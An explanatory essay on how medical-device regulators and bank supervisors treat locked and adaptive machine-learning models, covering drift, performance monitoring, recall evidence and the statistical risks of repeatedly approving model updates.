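# Locked and adaptive algorithms under medical device and bank model rules, and what predictability costs

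## What locked and adaptive algorithms are, and what regulators mean by predictability

Machine-learning models derive their behaviour from data, so new data can improve them after release. Medical device regulators and bank supervisors wrote their rules for products and models that stay the same once checked, so both have had to decide when a changed model needs another check. A locked algorithm is a model whose parameters do not change in use, so the same input gives the same output until a new version is released. An adaptive algorithm is a model that changes in response to new data after release, either automatically or in batches that people approve.

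The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, described a hypothetical program for reading chest X-rays in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The program looks for misplaced feeding tubes in hospital patients and helps to order the radiologist's queue. Its maker might later want to retrain it on X-rays from the hospitals that use it, so that it misses fewer misplaced tubes. The maker might also want it to alert nurses directly when it is highly confident, or to look for pneumonia on the same X-rays. Under the FDA's proposal, the maker could retrain the program and add the nurse alerts without another review if it had described both changes in a plan that the agency accepted along with the original device. Adding pneumonia could require a new application,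 because it is a different medical task with its own expert-labelled images and tests.

Banks face the same question with credit scores. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's probability of default from income, debts and repayment record, and 6% of the borrowers it rates at 4% go on to default. The bank could recalibrate the model, adjusting its probabilities to match observed rates without relearning the whole model. It could instead move the cut-off for granting a loan, fit a new model to recent loans, or add an input such as current-account transactions. Each of these is an update, meaning any change to a released model. A US bank would not ordinarily ask a regulator's permission for any of them. Its own staff, or outsiders it hires, would check the new version, and examiners might later review how well they had done it.

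### From fixed parameters to continuous learning

The FDA introduced the words "locked" and "adaptive" into US device policy in a 2019 paper. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019), a law firm's note, called the paper the agency's first policy document on how it might regulate devices that use AI. The FDA's paper created no requirements. The agency wanted comments before drafting guidance, and it acknowledged that it might need new powers from Congress to implement the framework fully.

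The FDA gave static look-up tables, decision trees and "complex classifiers" as examples of locked algorithms, so even a neural network with millions of parameters is locked if nothing alters them in use. The FDA describes an adaptive algorithm as one that changes through a defined process with two stages. The algorithm first learns, for instance from new cases in the training data, and is updated only when the new version goes into use. These stages can be far apart, as in another of the FDA's hypothetical devices, a phone app that helps dermatologists assess skin lesions. The maker's own copy learns from real-world images and improves, but the copy on dermatologists' phones doesn't change until the maker has finished testing.

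Several arrangements fall between a model that never changes and one that learns from every case. In batch retraining, the maker collects new data for a while, trains a new version, tests it and decides whether to release it. Scott Gottlieb, in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.* (2019), said that the AI devices authorised up to then generally worked this way, with makers modifying them at intervals and checking each new version by hand. Gottlieb called these devices locked, which is true of each version, although the product as a whole adapts over the years.

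In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) worked through an example using a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They retrained the model after every batch of patient records, tested each version on the same held-out set of 4,067 patients, and applied fixed rules to reach one of four verdicts: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinicians, or reject. The model passed after each of five batches of real data from one hospital, catching 74% to 75% of sepsis cases. When the researchers contaminated the training data with records from another hospital, the share of cases caught (the model's sensitivity) fell to 70.2%, compared with 72.3% for the first version, and the verdict was to send the new version to clinicians. A deliberately corrupted batch reduced sensitivity to 42.8%, and that version was rejected. Because the researchers engineered these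 failures and chose illustrative thresholds, the results show that the rules sort versions as designed, but are weak evidence of how well the rules would handle unplanned problems on a ward.

If an "approve" verdict released the new version without a human signature, the arrangement would become scheduled automatic retraining. The model would still not change between scheduled updates, and each version would pass a test before anyone relied on it.

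Continuous learning removes that pause. Gottlieb's example was a program that finds breast cancer on mammograms and keeps learning from use, growing more confident about which lesions are cancerous or identifying subtypes. Two identical mammograms read a day apart could get different answers. Bank regulators call this "dynamic updating". Five US financial agencies described it in their 2021 *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and Finadium's *US agencies probe financial institutions' use of AI* reproduced the description: some AI approaches can update on their own, sometimes without human interaction. In a passage carried by the legal news site JD Supra, the agencies worried that a model that evolves on its own is hard to review and validate, particularly when outside circumstances change, as in an economic downturn.

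A model can also vary by place. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, distinguishes two ways of fitting a device to a hospital. Customisation means choosing settings from a range the maker has validated. Localisation means retraining the model on the hospital's own data, after which two hospitals with the same product may get different readings of the same scan. The banking equivalent is a score that a lender built for car loans and then refits or reuses for credit cards.

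Almost no products on sale adapt continuously. Afdideh and colleagues count more than 1,500 AI devices with FDA clearance or authorisation by June 2026, and write that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation. The practical dispute is therefore usually about updates from one locked version to the next, rather than whether a device may change itself in the clinic. It concerns how much evidence a maker needs, who reviews that evidence, and how long users wait.

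### Three meanings of predictability

Predictability can mean repeatable output, so that the same X-ray gets the same answer today and next year. This is the only kind of predictability that locking a model ensures. Predictability can also mean known performance, where somebody has measured how often the program errs on the kind of patients it now serves, or a known process of change, where the maker has written down in advance what may change, using which data and after which tests.

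Suppose a locked algorithm that checks X-rays for misplaced tubes catches 90% of them and correctly passes 90% of good placements. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 tubes are misplaced, it raises 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so half its alarms are right. In a hospital with more practised staff, where only 20 in 1,000 are misplaced, it raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about 16% are right. Its parameters have not changed, and it still gives the same answer for any given film. If the second hospital also has different scanners, the 90% figures may no longer hold, and someone would have to measure them again there to find out.

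Regulators accept that locking a model does not guarantee consistent performance. In its current glossary of AI terms, the FDA writes only that locked models "can help ensure consistent performance". IMDRF, the international forum of medical device regulators, warns that a device with an unchanged model can still grow steadily less accurate through drift, meaning change in its patients, its inputs or the way clinicians work.

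A maker could instead retrain the reader every month and test each version on a fresh sample of the hospital's own patients. The reader might then classify the same borderline film as a misplacement in March and as normal in April, but the hospital would have a current error rate for the version in use. The lost repeatability could matter a good deal to a radiologist comparing two films of one patient, while the error rate matters more to a manager deciding whether to keep the product.

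Knowing the process for approving updates also doesn't tell users how each version will perform. In the sepsis experiment of Afdideh and colleagues, the rules for releasing a version were fixed throughout. One version that passed caught 74.2% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 6.8% of patients without sepsis. A later version that also passed caught 82.4% and raised false alarms for 14.4%. Some clinicians would prefer the later version, but false alarms would have doubled on a ward that switched from the first to the second, even though everyone knew the release procedure in advance.

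*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, which responded to the FDA's 2019 proposals, uses the term "the update problem" for the choice between authorising one fixed version of a model and authorising a model that can learn. It argues that regulators should focus on whether AI is reliable overall on new data and whether it treats similar patients similarly. This puts known performance ahead of repeatable output. Treating similar patients similarly is a separate requirement, and it is awkward for a model that learns continuously, which might treat two nearly identical patients differently because it was updated between their visits.

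### Permission before sale, and validation by the bank

A company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell a medical device in the United States, except for some low-risk products. It applies through a premarket submission, which may be a 510(k), which argues that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market; a De Novo request, for a new type of device of low or moderate risk; or a premarket approval application, for the riskiest devices. Permission covers the device as the maker described it. Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019), a law firm's note, describes the agency as historically seeking validation (evidence that the product meets its intended use) of a "frozen device design". A later change to a device with a 510(k) may require a new submission if it could bring a new risk of significant harm, weaken a safeguard against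 such harm, or significantly affect what the device does clinically. The maker records smaller changes in its own files. In 2019 the FDA expected that much retraining on new data would need review. In the European Union, a notified body (a private assessor that a national authority designates) examines all but the lowest-risk devices before sale, and makers of AI devices must satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the EU's AI Act.

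A US bank needs no such permission to use a new credit score. The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It covers model risk, the potential for harm to a bank from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Validation is a critical check of whether a model is sound and performs as expected. The bank arranges it, generally before first use, though an urgent business need can justify using a model earlier under tighter limits. The agencies also look for "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to force changes. When a model's performance slips, the bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. The OCC's *Model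 Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance to national banks, adds that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. However, a bank does need a supervisor's approval to use certain models that set its capital requirements.

Device law starts from the version that the regulator saw, and a significant update can legally stop a device maker from selling its product. A bank mostly manages such an update internally, though examiners may inspect it afterwards. US bank guidance doesn't generally expect a model to stay fixed. It focuses on known performance and the quality of the bank's own checks.

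### The price of predictability

When a system's behaviour must be known in advance, patients, borrowers and firms give up some combination of accuracy, time, useful features and money spent on review. Another hypothetical device from the FDA's 2019 paper shows how this can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it to catch more cases. The new version catches no more, but it can predict instability 15 minutes before it starts, with the same sensitivity. The accepted plan covered detection, and its tests were not designed for forecasts, so the agency might review a new plan before the maker could sell the software as a predictor. Patients would wait longer for the earlier warning, but somebody would check that the forecast worked.

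Critics describe the drawbacks of predictability more often than they measure them. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, write that approval can take more than a year for some AI devices, and that the data makers gather in the meantime go unused. They also report 53,315 supplements, the filings for significant changes, against 1,678 devices with premarket approval by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device (the paper prints 3,177, which doesn't match its own totals). The count includes every kind of device with this form of approval, so it shows how routine change is in medical technology, but not how much review hinders AI in particular. Robert Califf, as FDA commissioner, agreed with the critics in principle. According to FDAnews' *Califf Sees Adaptive Algorithms Capable of Change in Medical Devices*, he thought fixed algorithms were "probably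 not a good idea" for most of the exciting areas ahead, and expected algorithms that learn under proper supervision to keep getting better. Whether they do has to be tested, since a model can also learn from bad data.

Rules that demand predictability could affect AI systems in three ways. Systems may be frozen, because makers leave an ageing model alone when each improvement means another review. Long gaps between versions while accuracy falls would be evidence of this. Systems may also be less capable, because firms choose simpler models or drop features that they cannot easily justify. IMDRF accepts that explainability may trade off against performance, but testing for a real loss means comparing the approved model with a stronger alternative on the same patients or borrowers. Finally, systems may be more auditable, meaning an outsider can establish which version produced a given output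 and what tests that version had passed. These effects can occur together, since a model that has not changed for five years is easy to audit but may be wrong more often than it was at the start.

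## How a fixed model loses accuracy, and how the loss is detected

A locked algorithm keeps applying a relation it learned from old data, so its accuracy depends on how closely today's patients or borrowers resemble the earlier ones. The inputs can change, the outcome can become rarer or more common, or the relation between inputs and outcome can change. These kinds of drift call for different repairs, and the most common checks detect only some of them.

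### Where drift comes from

Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital that moves its MRI machines from 1.5 to 3 tesla, a stronger magnetic field. Patients have the same diseases, but the program now receives images unlike those it trained on, and its performance can fall. Similarly, a lender that starts advertising to students may get applications from people with almost no credit history. The model still scores them, extrapolating from borrowers who were mostly older.

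When an outcome becomes less common, a larger share of a model's alarms can be false even if the model tells cases apart as well as ever, as with the program that checks X-rays for misplaced tubes. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity detects 80% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. If 100 of every 1,000 people tested have the disease, the test raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alarms are correct. If only 50 have it, the test raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so 30% are correct.

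Simple arithmetic can repair this kind of drift. The odds of disease before testing have fallen from 1:9 to 1:19, so the maker can multiply the odds of every prediction by 9/19. The odds of disease after a positive result then change from 8:9, a 47% probability, to 8:19, or 30%. The correction works as long as sick patients and healthy patients each look the same as they did before.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcome, which engineers call concept drift, is harder to repair. The pandemic produced a clear case in consumer credit. The CARES Act, the US relief law of March 2020, required lenders to keep reporting an account as current if it had been current before they granted the borrower payment relief. A clean recent record could then belong to someone who had paid every month or to someone who had paid nothing since April. Suppose 2% of borrowers with clean records normally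 default. If a tenth of them are now on payment relief and 12% of that group will default, while the rest default at the usual rate, the overall rate rises to 3%, which is 1.5 times what the model predicts. Multiplying everyone's odds by one number would overstate the risk of the steady payers and understate the risk of the others, so the lender needs a new input that marks payment relief, or a new model. These figures are only an illustration, because lenders rarely publish how their models performed through 2020, but hospitals have produced better measurements of how models lose accuracy.

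### Evidence from models that nobody updated

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used six years of records from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, covering 409,307 emergency visits. Their model estimates each child's probability of admission on arrival, and the sum of these probabilities forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day. The researchers trained the model on the first year and tested it on the next five, leaving one copy unchanged and retraining others at nine intervals, from every week to every three years. In 2019 the unchanged copy's daily forecast was off by an average of 2.7 beds. By 2024 its average error was 10.6 beds, in a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day through the emergency department, while the copy retrained weekly was off by 1.8.

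The unchanged model lost much less of its ability to rank patients, with its AUROC falling from 0.852 to 0.799. The AUROC, a standard measure of ranking, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Most of the deterioration came after January 2022, when covid-19 spread widely in Western Australia, and it involved more than one kind of drift. The inputs had changed, since a separate program could tell visits in 2022–2024 from those in the training year almost without error. The relation between admission and inputs such as triage priority had also changed. Monthly retraining did nearly as well as weekly, with an average error of 2.7 beds against 2.6 over the five years, and used a quarter of the computing.

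Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in a longer and much larger study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They trained models on operations that US veterans' hospitals performed in 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days, then used them to score 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. All three fixed models lost calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed rates, and classified fewer patients correctly. The readmission model declined most. Readmissions had fallen from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%. The model correctly flagged a growing share of them while its overall accuracy fell, as one would expect if it overstated risk and flagged too many patients.

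Davis and colleagues recalibrated a second set of models whenever their monitoring software detected worsening calibration. Over ten years they did this twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. For readmission, recalibration restored both calibration and accuracy, though the model then caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start. For death and pneumonia, it stabilized calibration but did not restore accuracy. Averages also hid how much faster the fixed pneumonia model's accuracy fell for Black patients than for white patients, and recalibrating on the whole population did not close that gap.

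Other fixed models have held up well, at least at ranking patients by risk. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* compares ten models that predict deaths in Hong Kong's public intensive care units. Each was built from a single year of data, from 2008 to 2017, and all were tested on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 model and 0.881 for the best, which used data from 2013. A hospital that had kept the 2008 model would have ranked patients almost as well, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities were still accurate.

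*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* follows a fixed 2016 model of severe tooth loss through later rounds of a US health survey. By 2024 the model's AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but it overpredicted cases that year, with 79 occurring for every 100 predicted. On a different national survey it underpredicted, with 135 cases occurring for every 100 predicted.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses a registry of intensive care in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes two degrees of drift. In level drift, overall risk changes but the relative weight of each predictor stays the same, so resetting the baseline is enough. In structural drift, the weights themselves change and the model needs refitting. Although 15 of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death changed significantly over the decade, the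 changes partly cancelled each other out, and the researchers found only level drift. Their model still ranked patients well but predicted too many deaths. A fixed model may therefore keep ranking cases well for years after its probabilities have become too inaccurate for estimating bed needs or pricing loans.

Moving a model to another hospital can affect its accuracy as much as the passage of time. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that use a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of medical records software. Each system had already tuned the model on its own past patients, but the AUROC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13%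 and 26% of alarms were correct. Differences in how common sepsis was explain only part of that range. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest sepsis rate, 2.2%, and 20% of its alarms were correct. The University of Michigan had a sepsis rate of 5.9%, but only 13% of its alarms were correct because the model wrongly flagged far more of its patients without sepsis.

Epic's older version, released in 2018, did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. The gap between the two versions doesn't show how much the older one has declined, because earlier outside tests had already found it weak, and Wong and colleagues point to flaws in its design, such as using antibiotic orders as a predictor.

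### How monitoring detects drift

The most direct check compares predictions with outcomes. If a bank has 1,000 loans that its model rated at a 4% risk of default, it should see about 40 defaults, give or take a dozen by chance. Sixty defaults would give an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.5, which is too high to attribute to chance. The bank can repeat this check for each band of predicted risk. If defaults exceed predictions by the same proportion in every band, the model's baseline risk is too low, and a single correction will largely fix it. If low-risk borrowers default more than predicted and high-risk borrowers less, the predictions are too extreme and the bank has to move them toward the average (the calibration slope is below 1).

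Davis and colleagues automated this check. Their software adjusted its calibration curve as outcomes accumulated, and a drift detector raised an alert when calibration errors grew. The detector also identified the stretch of recent cases that reflected the new conditions. A test on those cases then determined whether to leave the model alone, shift its baseline or recalibrate it more flexibly, with a preference for small changes.

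A control chart can work without outcome data. The user plots a quantity each week, draws a line at its historical mean and sets limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away. A point outside the limits prompts an investigation. If a model normally raises alarms for 10% of 1,000 patients a week, the limits fall at about 7.2% and 12.8%. Davis and colleagues describe a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% in the first months of the pandemic, which led to its temporary shutdown. In the example above, a rise of that size, from 10% to 14.3%, would cross the upper limit at once, but a slow climb to 12% might not.

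*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic uses such charts for 17 imaging programs that it developed. Weekly counts for two of them dropped to zero because the programs had stopped receiving images. In one case somebody had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, and in the other a change to the clinic's computer systems had cut the program off. The clinic's software also sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or an image setting leaves its earlier range, and staff run statistical tests that compare new scans with the development data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* sets out how the maker of a program for diabetic eye disease could run similar tests, periodically comparing incoming images with its validation data as part of the surveillance that EU device law requires.

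Banks, whose supervisors expect them to monitor models in use, commonly condense such a comparison into one number, the population stability index. The bank divides its scores into bands and notes the share of people it expects in each band, e, usually from the data behind the model. It then takes the share it now observes, a, and adds up (a − e) ln(a/e) across the bands. In this example each of five bands should hold 20% of applicants, but new applicants have moved toward the riskier end:

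| Score band | Expected share (e) | Observed share (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Safest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By convention, banks read a value below 0.10 as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as a moderate shift worth investigating, and anything higher as a large shift that may call for a new model. The 0.135 here is a moderate shift. These rules of thumb suit large samples better than small ones. For small shifts, the index roughly equals the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of applicants, n. With five bands, chance alone therefore produces an average index of about 4/n, which is negligible for 10,000 applicants but 0.10 for 40.

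The index does not measure outcomes. If borrowers in the five bands default at rates of 12%, 6%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the shift in the table raises the overall default rate among applicants from 4.8% to 6.1%, but the model's predictions for each band are still correct. Conversely, if the default rate in every band doubled while the mix of applicants stayed the same, the index would be zero.

The drift detector that Afdideh and colleagues built for their sepsis experiment has the same limitation, because it compares only inputs. It flagged every batch of patients from a second hospital once batches held about 500 people, and it raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. It missed some smaller batches, so a small clinic might wait a long time for a reliable warning.

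### Why drift goes unnoticed

Calibration checks need outcomes, which take time to arrive. A hospital knows within weeks whether a surgical patient has died or been readmitted. A credit model typically predicts default over a year or more, so a lender that finds a problem today is learning about loans it made at least a year ago. In radiology, the right answer may depend on a later biopsy or an expert's second reading. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as frequently manual and reactive, and often dependent on such confirmed answers. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. A common monitoring method was to compare the program's results with radiologists' reports by hand.

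Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose a sepsis model raises 100 alarms, and 40 of those patients would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors give early antibiotics and prevent 15 of the cases. The records then show 25 correct alarms instead of 40, so the model appears to have declined even though its predictions are as good as before. The model can also appear better than it is if its alarms lead to more testing and therefore more diagnoses. Retraining on such records can make the model's predictions worse.

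A lender also never sees how the people it rejects would have repaid. If it declines everyone whose predicted default risk is above 8%, and the true risk in that group falls to 5%, it can't detect the mistake from its own data and will keep turning away good customers. It can detect when it has wrongly accepted borrowers, because they eventually miss payments. To learn about the people it rejects, a lender can look up how they repaid loans from other firms, or accept a small random sample of applicants it would normally decline and bear the losses.

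### Adverse-event reports and recalls

US device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices. Two types of product, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. Makers classed two of the reports as deaths and did not blame the device in either.

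Gradual decline does not count as a reportable event in the FDA's system, which collects reports one event at a time. Babic and colleagues illustrate the problem with a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. The device is badly calibrated, but no single result proves it, because an 80% prediction allows for one patient in five to be healthy. The fault appears only when somebody compares many predictions with actual diagnoses. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers also file quarterly updates on performance and on changes in the data or the conditions of use.

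Recalls show more about how AI devices fail, though still little about drift. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Of these events, 43% came within a year of authorisation, but that share is inflated because many of the devices were new and had had little time to fail late. Survival estimates that allow for this still put the highest risk in the first year, with 3.4% of devices recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

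This pattern suggests flaws present at release more than slow decay. It does not rule out decay, because Lee and colleagues relied on the causes that makers gave, and none of their categories was for drift. The largest category, diagnostic or measurement errors, covered 109 events and could include some caused by drift. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, which a maker might well use to repair a model that had drifted.

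*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counts 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 1.2 years between authorisation and recall. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the most frequent problems were people using the software in ways the maker had not expected (12 recalled devices), faults in running it (11) and unexpected output (10). Either drift or an ordinary programming error could produce unexpected output.

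### Which devices to monitor

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA wrote that makers of many AI devices rely mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour as conditions change. It asked what people measure once a device is in use, which tools and data they use, what level of decline triggers a response, how users affect performance, and what makes monitoring difficult. It was most interested in methods already working at scale in clinics. The document proposed no policy, and comments closed on December 1, 2025. The FDA (2026) raised monitoring again in an August discussion paper on generative AI devices. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. In December, Yesil (2026) reported in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI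 Monitoring Infrastructure* that the agency had signed a contract for a monitoring system.

Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, propose extra surveillance only for devices that can give different outputs for identical inputs and whose errors carry a medium or high risk of harm. Ordinary safety reporting would cover all other devices. For adaptive models, the maker would rerun its premarket tests one, three, six and twelve months after installation, and then yearly. For devices with randomness in their design, such as those built on language models, hospitals would track errors continuously and pool the results. Coleman and Pencina oppose monitoring every device closely largely because resources are limited. The FDA lacks the staff to watch every product, and a hospital would need different experts to check a sepsis model and a prostate cancer model, which poorer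 hospitals could not afford.

The evidence on fixed models counts against using unpredictability to decide which models need surveillance. The unchanged model in Perth would always give the same output for the same child, yet its error roughly quadrupled in five years. Rerunning the original tests would not have revealed this, because a locked model gets the same score on the same test data however much its patients have changed. Coleman and Pencina do allow hospitals to add their own data, and they also treat unrepresentative training data as a reason for surveillance, which would bring in some fixed models. But data that represented a hospital's patients when the device was installed can stop representing them later.

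They could fairly answer that a wrong bed forecast seldom injures anyone, and it makes sense to concentrate scarce staff on devices that can do serious harm. But among those devices, hospitals can judge where monitoring is needed better by how fast patients, equipment and treatment are changing than by whether the same scan always gets the same answer. For other programs, hospitals could still monitor the inputs and how often the program runs, as the Mayo Clinic does, without establishing the right answer for every patient.

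## What can go wrong when a model is updated

Updating is the usual fix for a model that has lost accuracy, but an update can also do harm. The new version may be worse than the old one in a way that its test misses. It may also pass every test and still leave patients or borrowers worse off than they were several versions ago.

### Small losses that add up

A test of a new version has to allow some apparent loss, because two equally good versions rarely score the same on a limited sample. The largest loss allowed is called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose a program detects 85% of cases of a disease, and its maker may release any version whose detection rate is no more than 2 points below that of the version in use. If each update is truly 1.5 points worse than the last, every update is within the margin, but after five of them the program misses 22.5% of cases instead of 15%. If the maker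 had compared each version with the original, the second update would have failed because it was 3 points worse.

A new drug can win approval by proving nearly as good as an existing one. If the next drug only has to match the newcomer, the standard slips, a problem drug researchers had already named bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) applied the term to medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the FDA proposed letting makers release changes under a protocol agreed in advance. The proposal did not specify how such a protocol should test a new version, so the researchers simulated several possible rules. They expected creep to be a greater danger than with drugs because software is quick and easy to change. Even a maker acting in good faith might release a weaker model while trying to make it cheaper or easier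 to interpret.

Feng and colleagues required each new version to be better on either sensitivity or specificity, and no more than 5 points worse on the other. Performance can still creep downward under this rule. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each proposal looks acceptable on its own, but after two of them both measures are down 1.25 points.

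They ran each simulation 50 times under six policies. The table shows average sensitivity for five of the policies in three situations. The sixth, a variant of the error-budget policy, gave almost the same results in these situations.

| Policy | Versions slowly worsen (final) | Versions improve, then alternately worsen and improve (final) | Model retrained on growing data (average over the run) |
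|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve every version | Falls to guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, under an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

When versions slowly worsened, comparing each one only with its predecessor let sensitivity fall by about 7 points and specificity by nearly as much. Comparing with the original prevented most of that loss, but it worked badly when the original was weak, because once the program had improved well beyond it, a later version could lose much of the gain and still pass. Comparing with every approved version worked in both situations.

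The main drawback of stricter update policies was delay. In the last column, where the first model was trained on only 20 patients, every policy that allowed updates eventually reached a sensitivity above 95%. The stricter policies took longer, so their average sensitivity over the run was about 10 points lower than if the maker had released every update.

These results assume that the patients stay the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated model versions whose relative performance rose and fell in cycles. The error-budget policy then approved inferior versions when they happened to look better, and final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a model that was never updated. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data keep the same distribution, and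 looks for policies that handle shifts. This restriction is serious because drift is one of the main reasons to update a model.

### Repeated testing and what the remedies cost

A maker that tests enough updates will eventually approve one by luck. Suppose an update that improves nothing has a 5% chance of passing a test for improvement. The chance that 20 such updates all fail, if the results are independent, is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A maker that proposes one version a month reaches 20 in under two years.

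Reusing the same test data to compare versions tends to make the best-scoring one look better than it is. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on the same 400 sick patients, and each version truly detects 80% of cases. Chance will typically move each score by about 2 percentage points. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best score would average almost 84%, but that version would still detect 80% of cases in use. Versions of one model tend to miss the same patients, which reduces the overestimate, but it grows as the team learns which adjustments raise the score on those patients.

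Results for individuals can also change when a model's score does not. If the old and new versions each find 85 of 100 cases, the new one could miss 15 people whom the old one found. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) study the stability, arbitrariness and fairness of updates to clinical models. They warn that updates are necessary when training data become outdated but can introduce new risks.

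The simplest remedy for repeated testing is an error budget. A maker planning 20 tests can allow each a 0.25% chance of a false pass, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. Feng and colleagues used a more flexible budget, in which each test uses up part of the allowance and the maker regains it after a set period. In their variant, the maker also regains some by proving a real improvement. If the allowance were never restored, it would shrink until even good updates could hardly pass.

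Stricter tests need more patients. Suppose two versions are equally good overall but disagree about 10% of sick patients. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss, with a 5% risk of a false pass, a maker needs about (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / 0.02², or roughly 1,550 sick patients. At a 0.25% risk, it needs about 3,300. If one patient in 20 has the disease, the maker must collect records on about 31,000 people at the 5% risk and 67,000 at the 0.25% risk.

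Checking only that the observed loss is below 2 points, without this calculation, is much less strict. With the same 1,550 sick patients, a version that is truly 1.5 points worse would pass that check 73% of the time but would pass the proper test only 15% of the time. Requiring statistical evidence therefore slows bio-creep considerably, even without a fixed baseline.

Fresh test data solve the problem of reuse, but the maker has to collect them again for every version. A group of hospitals that sees 5,000 relevant patients a month would need over six months to reach 31,000, and patients would get the old version during that time. A fixed baseline needs less new data, since the maker can run the original and the new version on the same patients. However, it can block a change that doctors want, such as one that lowers sensitivity by 3 points but halves the false alarms. Feng and colleagues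 concluded that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without a large sacrifice in accuracy. They suggested that experts review the product thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle updates in between.

### AEGIS, a worked release rule

Afdideh and colleagues designed AEGIS, the procedure behind their sepsis experiment, to turn principles like these into rules that software can apply. It uses each new batch of patients to check how conditions have changed, then adds that batch to the training set. It also keeps a fixed test set that is never used for training. The software calculates accuracy, differences between demographic groups, and a drift score, which is the share of 34 monitored inputs whose distribution has shifted.

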